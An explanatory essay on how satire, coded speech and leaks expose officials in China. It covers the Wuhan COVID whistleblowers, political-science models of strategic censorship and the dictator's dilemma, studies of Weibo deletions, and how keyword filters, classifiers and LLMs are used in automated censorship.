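# Satire, Coded Speech and Leaks Under Automated Censorship

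## Formal and informal ways of holding power to account

Satire, coded speech and leaks are ways of exposing officials outside courts, elections and the licensed press. People in authoritarian states rely on them most, because formal routes there are often slow, useless or dangerous. Governments have long tried to suppress all three. They and the companies they regulate now do much of this through automated enforcement, meaning software that detects rule-breaking speech and acts on it with little or no human decision in each case. Most research on its effects concerns China, where the law makes platforms liable for what their users post, so the findings may not apply to other countries.

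Holding an official to account means making him answer for his conduct and face consequences for it. In a much-cited 2007 article, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens divided this into steps: the official must explain himself to an audience, the audience can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. Explanation and consequences can each occur without the other. A minister may explain himself at length and keep his job, or a ruler may sack him overnight without hearing an explanation.

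A formal channel is a recognised route for complaint or opposition, such as a court, an election, a petition office, a licensed newspaper or the appeal form on a social media platform. If a school feeds its pupils spoiled food, parents can write to the education bureau, sue, vote against the mayor or talk to a reporter, and somebody then has a duty, at least on paper, to respond. Informal accountability means exposing or shaming the powerful without using such a route. A kitchen worker might post photographs of the invoices online. Parents who fear for their children's places might complain online about "the chef" when they mean the headmaster, and someone might draw the headmaster eating lobster. Nobody has to respond, but these acts can put pressure on the headmaster if he fears embarrassment or the attention of his superiors.

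Leaks give outsiders new facts, ideally in a form they can check. Coded speech uses wording, images or gestures that insiders understand and censors may miss, so it helps people share those facts without having them deleted. Satire can show people that others share their opinion. For example, every parent at a school may already despise the headmaster but assume the others don't, until half the town forwards a cartoon mocking him. Each channel is weak alone, since leaked documents have little effect if people can't share them, and mockery doesn't prove wrongdoing.

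The political scientist James Scott gave the classic account of where such talk comes from in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). Drawing on slavery, serfdom, caste and village life in Malaysia, he distinguished the "public transcript", the way rulers and subordinates behave in front of each other, from the "hidden transcript", the criticism that subordinates voice behind the backs of the powerful. The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply as the great lord passes, and silently farts. Scott was most interested in how people express the hidden transcript openly but in disguise, as rumour, folk tale, euphemism or joke. *Why the everyday is essential*, a study of contention on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, describes users doing something similar when they weave sensitive remarks into mundane chat and so "hide in plain sight". But Scott's peasants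 and slaves could also talk out of their masters' hearing, and he was writing before people held their private conversations on a company's servers.

Scott explains how criticism survives without rights. The best-known evidence that informal pressure can also make officials behave better is Lily Tsai's *Accountability without Democracy* (2007). Tsai, a political scientist, asked why villages in rural China, often neighbors, differed so much in their public services. Temple associations and family lineages accounted for the gaps, while elections and direction from Beijing did not. Where such a group included the whole village and its officials, an official who got a road paved gained standing among people whose respect he wanted, and one who did nothing lost it.

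*Informal Institutions, Collective Action, and Public Investment in Rural China* (Xu and Yao, 2014) seriously challenges Tsai's account. The study followed 220 villages from 1986 to 2005. Villages whose leaders came from the largest clans invested considerably more, but Xu and Yao found little evidence that the clans held those leaders to account; the clans seemed to help them raise the money. The claim that informal groups matter therefore looks solid, but the claim that they work through accountability looks weaker. Tsai's mechanism also needs an official who cares what his neighbours think. An online joke doesn't put that kind of pressure on a provincial party secretary, though it can reach the people who appointed him.

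Some Chinese journalism operates within unwritten limits. Repnikova's *Media Politics in China* (2017) describes an unequal partnership in which central officials tolerate some investigative reporting, mainly because it exposes failures by local governments, while reporters avoid questioning the party's right to rule. Reporters working on these terms exposed the 2008 milk-poisoning scandal, among others. They use a formal channel, the licensed press, for purposes that the state may stop tolerating at any time.

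### Wuhan, December 2019 to March 2020

The first weeks of COVID-19 involved a leak, coded speech and satire. The most reliable dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology written for the US Congress in spring 2020.

On the afternoon of 30 December 2019, the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals an "urgent notice" about pneumonia cases of unknown cause at a seafood market. It leaked online within 12 minutes, and a second notice that evening leaked within ten. At about 4 p.m., Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, read a laboratory report that identified one patient's infection as SARS, the disease that had caused a global panic in 2002 and 2003. The patient in fact had the new coronavirus. Ai reported the finding through the formal channel, to three hospital departments, then circled it in red and sent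 a picture to a former classmate and a group of colleagues.

At 5:43 p.m. Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at the same hospital who did not know Ai personally, told a WeChat group of his medical school classmates about seven SARS cases and passed on the picture. He asked them not to circulate it outside the group, according to PBS's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19*. It spread widely anyway, and Li is now remembered as a whistleblower, although he was trying to warn his friends.

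The next morning journalists at Yicai, a state-owned financial outlet, called the health commission's public hotline, confirmed that the notices were genuine and published a story. Within three hours a machine translation appeared on ProMED, an American mailing list for disease alerts, where the headquarters of the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak. The commission made its first public statement 39 minutes after the ProMED post. On the same day the live-streaming platform YY added 45 terms about the illness to its keyword blocklist, according to *Censored Contagion II* (2020) by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab.

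Punishment followed quickly. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumours". On 2 January a hospital official gave Ai what she later called the harshest reprimand of her career, and ordered her to tell her department of more than 200 people, one by one, to say nothing. On 3 January the police summoned Li and had him sign a letter of reprimand for "untrue statements". In the letter, as translated by Human Rights in China, the police asked whether he understood that he would face punishment if he persisted; he wrote "Understood" and added a fingerprint. No judge took part; Chinese police may punish disturbances of public order without a trial, as the Library of Congress (2020) explained in an analysis of the case. Many accounts place Li among the eight, but the police announced the eight two days before they summoned him, and the Congressional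 Research Service does not settle whether he was one of them.

Wuhan's official count of infections reached 59 on 5 January. The health commission then published no updates while the city held its annual political meeting, from 6 to 10 January. On 11 January it put the count at 41, and it announced no new infections until the province's annual meeting had closed on 17 January. Authorities confirmed that the virus passed from person to person on 20 January and locked down Wuhan on 23 January, by which time about five million people had left.

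Li fell ill on 10 January. On 31 January he told his story on the microblogging site Weibo and posted the reprimand letter. The letter was in some ways a better leak than the first because the police had written it. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February.

By then people were apparently also mocking Xi Jinping. On 28 January he had told the head of the WHO that he was "personally" directing the response. Citizen Lab's tests on 3 February found WeChat blocking messages that combined "himself" with "emperor", or "himself" with "someone", a code for Xi. The tests recovered only the blocked terms, so we can only guess what people were writing, though messages containing the first pair were probably disrespectful.

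Ai's interview appeared in *People*, a state-owned magazine, on 10 March, the day Xi first visited Wuhan during the epidemic. She said she was not a whistleblower but the one who had handed out the whistles. ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*, a newsletter that translated part of the interview, quotes the analyst Ryan Manuel, who said it got into print because it did not directly criticise the central government and because a national magazine was outside the control of Wuhan's censors. That is Repnikova's bargain, but it did not protect the interview for long. The interview disappeared from the magazine's website the same day, and the issue soon vanished from newsstands, as Reporters Without Borders (RSF) recorded in *Whistleblowing doctor missing after criticizing Beijing's coronavirus censorship* (2020).

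Readers reposted the censored text in altered forms. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) described versions in romanised Chinese, Korean and the four-digit codes that telegraph clerks once used for Chinese characters. The Taipei Times (2020) counted at least five languages and 22 formats, including Morse code, emoji, Braille and the Elvish of *The Lord of the Rings*. Participants named the exercise after a party game in which players pass a flower round while someone drums, but replaced the flower with a whistle. Others mocked the deletion with a quotation from Harry Potter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Censored coronavirus news shows up again as emoji*.

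Almost nobody can read an article in Elvish. ChinaTalk judged the efforts "more protest art than anything else", and worried that they would end up as training material for the censors' algorithms. The code had become satire, a way for a great many people to show that they found the censors ridiculous.

The number of articles about the affair is harder to establish. Sun and Wright, in *Relay activism and the flows of contentious publicness on WeChat*, searched for articles from WeChat's public accounts that mentioned Ai or the whistle between 10 and 20 March and found 15,806. They read about 1,600 of them and judged 81% to be about the affair. They excluded posts they couldn't read because censors had already deleted them, so the true share may be higher. Posting peaked between 11 and 13 March, and they observed censorship easing from 15 March.

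### What the exposure changed

The leaked notices achieved the most, and did so within a day. Michael Ryan, the WHO's emergencies director, said that headquarters first heard of the outbreak from ProMED, not from the Chinese authorities, whose own timeline shows regular briefings starting on 3 January. The leak gave the outside world perhaps three days' extra warning. It made less difference inside the Chinese state, because Wuhan's health commission alerted Beijing on 31 December anyway. It also did not lead to a timely warning for Wuhan's residents.

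Li's death brought something closer to accountability. China's top anti-corruption agency sent investigators to Wuhan within hours, and on 19 March they declared the reprimand improper. The police withdrew it and apologised to his family the same day. Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) reports that an officer who had signed the letter in an absent colleague's name received a warning, and the station's deputy chief received a demerit. Yet according to the official findings printed in China Daily, the station had summoned Li in line with the city's arrangements for controlling the epidemic, which suggests that responsibility extended beyond the station. The investigators promised further inquiries into officials who had been slow to respond, but only police at the station were penalised that day.

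Officials also told the public that "hostile forces" had portrayed Li, a party member, as an opponent of the system. David Bandurski, in China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020), interpreted this as the leadership claiming Li for itself and ruling out any other version of him.

The party did remove more senior officials. The party secretaries of Hubei province and Wuhan were dismissed on 13 February, six days after Li died. Public anger may have hastened their removal, but the uncontrolled epidemic would have been reason enough, and the record doesn't show whether anger played a part. Sun and Wright credit the online campaign with helping to bring down Cai Li, party chief of Ai's hospital, who lost her position in August 2020. That is plausible, since many of the posts from mid-March onward were about Cai, but other causes could have arisen in the five months before she was removed.

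The rules on speech did not change. China's Supreme People's Court had published an article on 28 January suggesting that the public might have been safer had it believed the "rumour", but Quartz pointed out that this was neither a ruling nor an official statement. WeChat went on blocking phrases that contained Li's name, and by the middle of May Citizen Lab had collected 2,174 censored keywords about the pandemic. The group's earlier report, *Censored Contagion* (2020), had found that WeChat's filters caught neutral information as well as criticism. Some of the activists who archived deleted articles disappeared. Sun and Wright watched public attention move from censorship to Cai's alleged corruption, and then to other things.

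The Wuhan outbreak was also unusual because the whole country wanted the same information at once and the censors behaved erratically. Zhan Jiang, a media professor in Beijing, told reporters in March 2020 that the deletion system had collapsed "temporarily" and would recover.

### When software does the enforcing

In 2020, censors relied heavily on keyword lists and on matching files they had already banned, and staff judged the rest. A list of Chinese phrases does not catch an article in Korean. A large language model, which is an AI model trained on vast amounts of text to read, judge and write language, can interpret Korean, emoji and Morse code without a separate list for each.

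In September 2025, microphones at a military parade caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", and the colleague never received it. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026), the activist and former Hong Kong legislator Nathan Law presents this as a sign of what AI now makes possible. This is weak evidence, because a keyword list could have blocked the same word. His stronger point is that human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases, partly because repression removes the examples of dissent that the software would need to learn from.

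If software enforces the rules more completely than people ever did, satire, coded speech and leaks could take over from formal channels such as courts and newspapers, or close with them. Wuhan gives some reason to expect that they would close. The leaked notices reached Geneva because reporters at a licensed outlet could ring a hotline and publish the answer. Deleting Ai's interview produced a hundred copies of it, but only because a licensed magazine had printed an original. If the informal channels depend on the formal ones, software that shuts down the formal ones may also weaken the informal ones, in addition to deleting jokes directly. Rulers may not want that, since the more they punish criticism, the less they learn about what people think and how their own officials behave, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma.

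## Why some rulers leave room for criticism

The economist Ronald Wintrobe coined the term "dictator's dilemma." Summarizing his theory, Wintrobe (2001) argued that repression alone is not enough to keep a dictator in power, because every dictator is insecure about how much support he really has.

The standard example is Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader of Romania. In December 1989 he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled to cheer him, and the crowd jeered. He and his wife were dead within four days. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), who tell the story in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, think he had no idea how unpopular he was.

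Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view one does not privately hold because of social or political pressure. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a trivial event can bring down a government that looked unshakeable.

Suppose ten clerks all loathe their manager. The first will complain whatever the others do, the second will complain once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up complaining. If the second clerk were slightly more timid and waited for two colleagues, only the first would complain, and the manager would conclude that he had one unhappy clerk. Neither he nor the clerks could tell how close they were to a mutiny. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same reasoning to Eastern Europe in 1989, where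 people who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

Repression makes it harder for a ruler to learn what the public thinks of him, but it also gives him police to protect him, so it doesn't always leave him less secure. Gehlbach and colleagues put both effects into one model. Suppose the ruler and his opponents start out thinking there is a 40% chance that the public likes him. If it does, he hears praise. If it doesn't, he may hear praise anyway, from people who are afraid. In a mild regime, where fear produces false praise 10% of the time, hearing praise raises the chance that he is popular to 87%. His opponents stay at home and he has no dilemma. In a harsh regime, where fear produces false praise 90% of the time, hearing praise raises the chance only to 43%. He must then choose between paying to call out the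 security forces against a threat that may not exist and saving the money but risking his hold on power.

In the most repressive regimes, a ruler loses little by calling out the security forces, so he does it routinely. Rulers make Ceaușescu's mistake in moderately repressive regimes, where the ruler bets that the praise is sincere and his opponents bet that it isn't. Holding elections that an opposition can contest but will probably lose eases the problem, because a victory gives some information about the ruler's support. The journal version of the paper, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), adds that rulers who manage information in this way can sometimes use more repression.

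### A cap on bad news

Ceaușescu misjudged his own popularity. Rulers also need to know whether a county chief is stealing the road budget, and the county chief isn't going to report it. A newspaper might, but its readers would then learn how many other counties have the same complaint. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen built a mathematical model of this trade-off. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argued that under some conditions a regime does best by letting journalists investigate low-level officials, and by adjusting how much they may publish to the level of social tension. A draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), has the derivation in full. The game runs as follows:

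1. The central government sets a cap on how many local failures the press may report, a wage for officials, and a punishment for any official whose community features in a bad report.
2. Each official who gets a chance to steal decides whether to take it.
3. Each community does well or badly. This depends partly on its official's honesty and partly on national conditions that nobody observes directly, such as growth and inequality.
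4. Reporters publish the failures until they reach the cap, and then the censors stop them.
5. The government punishes the officials whom the reporters have exposed.
6. Communities look at the published total and decide whether to revolt. Only those doing badly want to, and a revolt is likelier to succeed the more of them join.

If 30% of communities are discontented and the government lets the press report discontent in only 10% of all communities, the press covers one case in three. The ruler can't see the other two-thirds either, so the officials responsible go unpunished.

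The cap works by keeping citizens unsure how many of them are discontented. With a cap of 10%, reports that stop at 6% reveal the true figure, but reports that stop at 10% show only that it is 10% or more. It might be 11%, in which case a revolt would almost certainly fail, or it might be 60%. This doubt keeps people at home if the government has set the cap low enough. A cap of 50% would not work, because once reports reached it, people would know that at least half the country was discontented.

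The assumption that the ruler knows as little as the public fits newspapers, where neither learns of a story that nobody writes. It fits social media less well, because a censor there can read a complaint, delete it and pass it to his superiors, so the state may learn what the public doesn't. The state still won't learn anything from people who don't post because they expect their complaints to be deleted.

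The punishment follows from some short algebra. Let g be the gain from corruption, β the share by which honesty cuts bad outcomes, and π a corrupt official's chance of exposure. An honest official can be unlucky, because his community may do badly for reasons beyond his control, so his chance of exposure is (1 − β)π. Honesty therefore lowers his chance of punishment by βπ. If the punishment is p, stealing earns him g and costs him an extra pβπ on average, and he stays honest as long as pβπ is at least g. Punishing people is costly, so the government chooses the smallest punishment that works:

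p = g/(βπ)

With g = 1 and β = 0.5, an official whose chance of exposure is 0.2 must face a punishment of 10. If tighter censorship halves that chance to 0.1, the punishment must double to 20. The government then punishes half as many officials twice as hard. Lorentzen shows that this always raises the total cost, because he assumes that the cost of each punishment rises faster than its severity. If the cost rises with the square of the severity, for example, each punishment costs four times as much and the total doubles. In the model, then, a freer press always lowers the cost of keeping officials honest, and the risk of revolt is the only reason to restrain the press.

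Limiting critical reporting in this way is difficult. Reporting must stay local, since one convincing exposé of the national leadership would reveal what the limit hides. Censors must stop the reporting promptly when it reaches the limit, and the government must resist tightening the limit once officials have behaved well. Lorentzen doubted that many regimes could manage all this, but thought that China's had done so since the early 1990s. He pointed out that censors there often let reporters investigate a scandal and then stopped the coverage, as they did with the slave labour at Shanxi brick kilns in 2007 and the schools that collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. One editor told him that censors stop the coverage because articles move from the facts to the causes as more of them appear. Producers of an investigative programme on state television reportedly had a quota for negative stories.

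### Rulers who need criticism less

Lorentzen treats the press as a way of catching what the party's inspectors miss. He attributes China's media opening to market reforms, which gave local officials many new ways to steal that party discipline couldn't detect. By the same argument, if inspectors get better at catching corrupt officials, the ruler gains less from tolerating journalists, who still pose as great a risk to him.

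AI could make such an improvement, for instance by comparing officials' bank records with their salaries, or land sales with market prices. Lorentzen doesn't discuss this in his papers, but it is easy to add to his formula. Software that caught one corrupt official in ten, and never accused an honest one, would deter theft with a punishment of 10 and no press. Real software would accuse some honest officials, and corrupt officials would try to tamper with the records it relied on.

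AI might also let regimes that now ban all criticism allow a little. Few regimes could run partial censorship because it takes a bureaucracy disciplined enough to halt reporting at exactly the right moment. Automated enforcement may make that easier, though the shortage of training examples that Nathan Law describes would limit how well it worked.

Oil, like better inspectors, can make a ruler less willing to tolerate a free press. *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) also starts from the idea that free media help a dictator discipline his bureaucrats. A ruler who lives on oil revenue depends less on competent bureaucrats than one who lives on taxes from farms and factories, so he has less reason to put up with journalists. The paper's statistical comparison of countries over time supports the theory. An earlier version, *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic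 Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, describes a secret service as the alternative to a free press, but its agents can collude with the bureaucrats they watch. Monitoring software might appeal to a ruler most as a replacement for these agents, because it doesn't take bribes, though the people who run it still might.

In Egorov and colleagues' theory, a dictator either allows free media or doesn't, while in Lorentzen's, a ruler can also choose any level of freedom in between. Researchers have been able to check what censors left alone on the Chinese internet.

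### Which posts the censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, used software to copy posts before censors could delete them. This was possible because in 2011 staff at Chinese websites deleted most banned posts by hand, often several hours after they appeared. During the first half of that year, the software collected 3,674,698 posts from 1,382 websites on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game. It then checked the posts repeatedly and found that about 13% had disappeared.

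The researchers had rated each topic's political sensitivity in advance, but the ratings were a poor guide to what censors deleted. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics, against 16% or 17% on the rest. Events mattered much more. The team found 87 sudden surges in discussion, traced each to an event, and compared the deletion rate during the surge with the rate at other times. The rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events linked to protest or other collective action, but fell by one point for government policies and by four for other news.

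They then compared what the posts said. In three cases linked to collective action, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether they attacked or defended the government. On three sensitive topics with no such link (the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices), censors deleted about 10%, again regardless of the writer's opinion. They left up a tirade claiming that officials in the city government of Yulin all kept mistresses. They deleted a post that condemned a man for bombing government buildings in Fuzhou and praised the state's record on compensating people for demolished homes. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, they also removed a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had caused a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which they always deleted at a high rate.

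King and colleagues concluded that the Chinese people were "individually free but collectively in chains". They reached the same view after a later randomised experiment, *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. The evidence fits Lorentzen's claim that rulers tolerate criticism and fear coordination, but not his claim that they cap criticism. Complaints about food prices surged without any increase in deletions, although his model predicts that a government would limit complaints about such a nationwide grievance. Perhaps censors applied a cap to newspapers and another rule to blogs.

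The category of collective action was also broad. It included any event involving someone who had organised protests before, such as Ai Weiwei's arrest, which a government might have other reasons to keep quiet. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, objects that the theory doesn't explain why some posts with no potential for collective action are deleted, or why some that plainly have it survive. The study also missed whatever keyword filters blocked before publication and whatever people were too frightened to write. King and colleagues acknowledged that the government probably cared most about this missing speech.

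### What rulers can learn from the posts they leave up

If rulers leave criticism up because it informs them, the criticism should contain useful information. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) looked for such information in 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, which they estimate to be about 95% of everything published there. A keyword search returned 2.5 million posts on protests and 5.3 million on corruption.

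These totals are too high. The researchers read 1,000 of the posts counted as protest posts and found that only 317 were about protests, partly because the Chinese word for a sit-in also begins a proverb about sitting quietly and reflecting on one's faults. Some posts may also have disappeared after the researchers' supplier copied them. Even so, hundreds of thousands of posts discussed protests, and the researchers estimate that about 668,000 described specific cases of corruption before the government had acted on them. People who wrote about these subjects kept posting roughly as often as anyone else, which suggests that the authorities weren't closing their accounts on a large scale.

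Qin and colleagues tested whether the posts could give early warning of unrest by imagining an alarm that went off whenever anyone in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) used a word connected with strikes. It would have gone off the day before 115 of the 130 strikes they knew about. It would also have gone off on 30% of all days in all prefectures, or about 900 times for every strike it caught, so officials would have had to read the posts to find the real warnings. The researchers estimated that this would take 2,080 hours over three years for the whole country, or about a third of one clerk's working time.

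Local governments were already using social media posts to anticipate protests. In May 2013 people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant. The city government saw the posts, declared the weekend working days and required pupils to attend school. A few hundred people turned up, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000.

The evidence on corruption is closer to what Lorentzen had in mind, but it is weaker than it first looks. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials charged with corruption to 480 uncharged officials in similar positions nearby. Between seven and two months before the charge, Weibo users mentioned both groups about equally often, but the charged officials appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that also mentioned corruption, compared with 0.4 for the others.

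The researchers then tested a rule of investigating anyone with at least one such post. It would have led to investigations of 192 officials, including 67 of the 200 who were charged. That is 34% of the charged officials, compared with 26% of the uncharged ones, so the rule is not much better than choosing at random. The large gap in the averages must come mostly from a few officials who drew a great many complaints. Censors may also have stopped protecting men who had already lost favour. Qin and colleagues checked this for one famous case, that of the politician Bo Xilai, and found no sign of it.

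Leaving the posts up carried some risk. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), the same researchers found that Weibo helped protests and strikes spread from city to city between 2009 and 2017, despite censorship. In Lorentzen's model, a well-chosen cap prevents revolt altogether, but the Chinese government evidently accepted some unrest in exchange for whatever it gained.

### Weak or divided censors

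All this assumes that the Chinese leadership meant to leave the criticism up, but perhaps it couldn't remove it. Qin and colleagues reject this, arguing that the central government has the tools to clean up social media if it wishes. But in those years people did most of the deleting by hand, and it is easier to find posts about one riot than every insult to every county chief. Overworked censors who dealt with the most dangerous posts first would leave much the same pattern as censors under orders to tolerate criticism. Lorentzen considered a version of this objection and replied that censors often permitted a story for a while and then stopped it. Overworked censors might do that too, stepping in only when a story grew. State television provides better evidence of intent. The party supervises it closely, yet in 1994 it began broadcasting its own investigations of official corruption, which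 a shortage of censors can't explain.

China's censors also had different aims. In *China's Media Censorship*, Tai (2014) analysed 1,403 secret instructions to the media from March 2007 to April 2013, which frustrated journalists and others had passed to the website China Digital Times. More than thirty bodies had issued them. Central censors concentrated on news that could threaten the regime. Provincial censors tried to hide bad news that might damage local careers, which is the news Lorentzen's ruler wants to see. A journalist told Tai that when local media suppressed reports of a local protest, the central propaganda department might never hear of it. The leaked instructions are not a random sample, and Tai thinks they over-represent the central bodies, so local concealment was probably more common than they suggest.

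Some criticism may therefore have survived because the officials it embarrassed had no power over the place where it appeared. Local politicians control the local press, but Weibo is a national company based in Beijing. Ai Fen's interview seems to have reached print for a similar reason. The central government benefits from this arrangement and could have ended it, so divided control and deliberate design can both explain it. But a ruler who relies on it needs local censors to stay weak, and cheap software could strengthen them. With such software, overwork would also no longer be an excuse for leaving criticism up. If complaints about county chiefs disappear once machines can find them all, then either the complaints were probably tolerated earlier because censors were short of staff, or local officials have gained control of the machines.

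## How automated enforcement finds and removes speech

No Chinese platform publishes its full procedure for finding and removing speech, but product descriptions, leaked staff manuals and outsiders' tests agree on the main steps, which platforms may run in a different order. Many smaller platforms buy their censorship tools from Tencent, Baidu or ByteDance, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The report relies heavily on the companies' own sales material, which probably flatters the products.

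Suppose a parent at the school with the spoiled food posts a cartoon of the headmaster eating lobster, captioned "The chef has dined. School gate, Friday, eight o'clock?" Local parents know that the chef is the headmaster and that the caption invites them to a protest.

### From keyword list to language model

The software first compares the caption with a list of banned terms. If it finds a match, it deletes the post or sends it to a human reviewer, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, and some terms count only in combination with others. China requires companies that offer chatbots and similar services to keep lists of at least 10,000 entries, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Part of the filter can also run on the user's own device. When a chat message on the live-streaming platform YY contains a match, the platform sends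 the text and the user IDs of the sender and recipient to the company's server, Zhang and Sastry (2025) report in *Censorship Chokepoints*.

A list is fast, costs little to run, and never misses a term that is on it. But it takes no account of meaning, so Qin and colleagues' search for protests on Weibo returned many unrelated posts. Written Chinese also has no spaces between words, so software has to work out where each one starts. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a study of disguised insults, discusses this difficulty. The parent's caption passes because it contains no banned term.

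To check a cartoon, software can extract any writing in the image and run it through the same list, or compare the image with files that censors have already banned. The comparison finds copies, but a new cartoon has no match. Newer software recognises arrangements of objects. Industry insiders gave Australia's ABC more than 230 pages of censorship instructions from Chinese platforms, including a 2022 manual for censors at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The manual discusses the photograph of a man blocking a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (Xiao, 2025) reports that the manual warns that an algorithm could flag anything resembling the scene, even "one banana and four apples in a line".

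A rule that broad must catch some harmless pictures of fruit, though Xiao gives no figures for how often the software applies it. Liu Lipeng, a former Weibo moderator, told Xiao that human censors enforced the same rule before there was AI, looking for objects lined up like tanks. The cartoon also passes because there is no rule about lobsters.

Lists and image rules catch only what someone thought of in advance. A classifier instead gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles posts that censors deleted. It might give the cartoon 0.4 for "politically sensitive". Engineers train the classifier on posts that staff have labelled, and it can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, such as a place and a time often appearing together in calls to protest. It does worse on anything unlike its training examples, including new jokes and scandals, and it reproduces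 the mistakes of the staff who labelled those examples.

With a large language model (LLM), staff can describe what they want to catch in ordinary sentences. They might give the model the cartoon, the caption and the earlier comments, and tell it to flag anything that encourages people to gather, even indirectly. If an earlier comment complains that the chef should spend less on his car and more on his pupils, the model can infer who the chef is. Rules are also easier to change, because staff can rewrite the instruction instead of labelling a new batch of posts, as they would have to for a classifier.

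An LLM still can't decode a reference that depends on information it doesn't have. If parents agreed on the nickname in person at the school gate, nothing in the text connects the chef to the headmaster. *Lost in Pronunciation* cites 2024 research that found LLMs were good at detecting explicit violations but that implicit meaning still needed manual review. Models have improved a lot since then, so they probably need less help with hints and irony, but they can still lack the local knowledge they need. Ryan and colleagues report that China's commercial models are also poor at Uyghur and Tibetan, because too few people speak these languages to make the work profitable. The state is paying for models that can monitor the two languages, and in the meantime companies advertise for reviewers who read them.

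### Thresholds, penalties and human reviewers

The software flags posts that score above a threshold somebody has chosen. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts break the rules. With the threshold at 0.8, the software might catch 50 of them and flag 20 harmless posts. With the threshold at 0.3, it might catch 90 and flag 800 harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both.

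Baidu's product uses scores to block some posts, limit how far others spread and queue others for human review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rules build up their own risk scores. Operators can also adjust the settings. According to leaked documents that Law describes, analysts using censorship systems exported by China review the software's alerts and then change its sensitivity. Liu told Xiao that all staff are on duty during what moderators call "censorship season", the weeks before the 4 June anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre.

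At 0.4, the cartoon would probably stay up, perhaps visible only to the parent who posted it and a few others. It would get more scrutiny if it spread, because Douyin videos that become popular may go through up to four levels of human checks. On a platform, the stop-start pattern that Lorentzen took as a sign of strategy may therefore only reflect which posts staff had time to check.

Reviewers get the posts that software can't settle. According to Baidu's material, these include satire, coded speech and anything else that depends on context. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found employers asking for "political acumen" and an eye for online trends, most often for 3,000 to 6,000 yuan (about $420 to $840) a month. A reviewer from the same town might recognise the headmaster, but a recent graduate three provinces away probably wouldn't, especially at the pace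 the job demands. ChinaFile puts frontline reviewers' workload at more than 10,000 items a day, or about four seconds each in a twelve-hour shift.

Reviewers also have good reason to delete a post they don't understand. Their instructions can change daily, they can be fired for mistakes, and Xiao quotes an internal memo with the advice "Delete first. Review later." A reviewer who doesn't understand the lobster may well remove it. Many of the advertised jobs also involve reporting what the software wrongly flagged or missed, including new slang, so that engineers can correct the software. Once a reviewer has explained a joke, the software is more likely to catch the next version by itself.

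### The dataset on an unsecured server

In March 2025 researchers described a dataset that a security researcher had found on an unsecured server. It contained 133,000 items and took up 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices. Each article came with the same written instruction to an LLM. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), which analyzes a small part of the data, shows that the LLM was instructed to act as a "meticulous and serious" annotator and put each article into one of 38 categories. The stated aim was to "filter the information for use in public opinion monitoring services".

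Most of the categories were ordinary ones, such as sport and culture. The author marked three as "highest priority": military matters, "social developments" and current affairs. Social developments covered social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods, and emergencies. This category included a story about a doctor jailed for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. A complaint about spoiled school meals would presumably belong there too.

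Political satire was also an explicit target, according to TechNadu's *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*. This is less certain than the three priorities, because TechNadu was relaying another outlet's reporting and China Media Project's analysis doesn't mention satire. If it is right, somebody wanted an LLM to detect satire, a job that Baidu's sales material leaves to people.

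Nobody has established who was behind the dataset. It sat on a Baidu server, but Baidu rents out servers, and China Media Project could not confirm that the company had created it. It also could not tell whether regulators had ordered the categories or a company had come up with them. Michael Caster of the rights organisation Article 19 pointed out that the data contains the term "public opinion work", which is associated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. But companies that sell reports on what people are saying use similar language. Their industry emerged after the brick-kiln scandal of 2007, when outrage spread online faster than officials could contain it. In 2013 local governments made up 57% of its clients.

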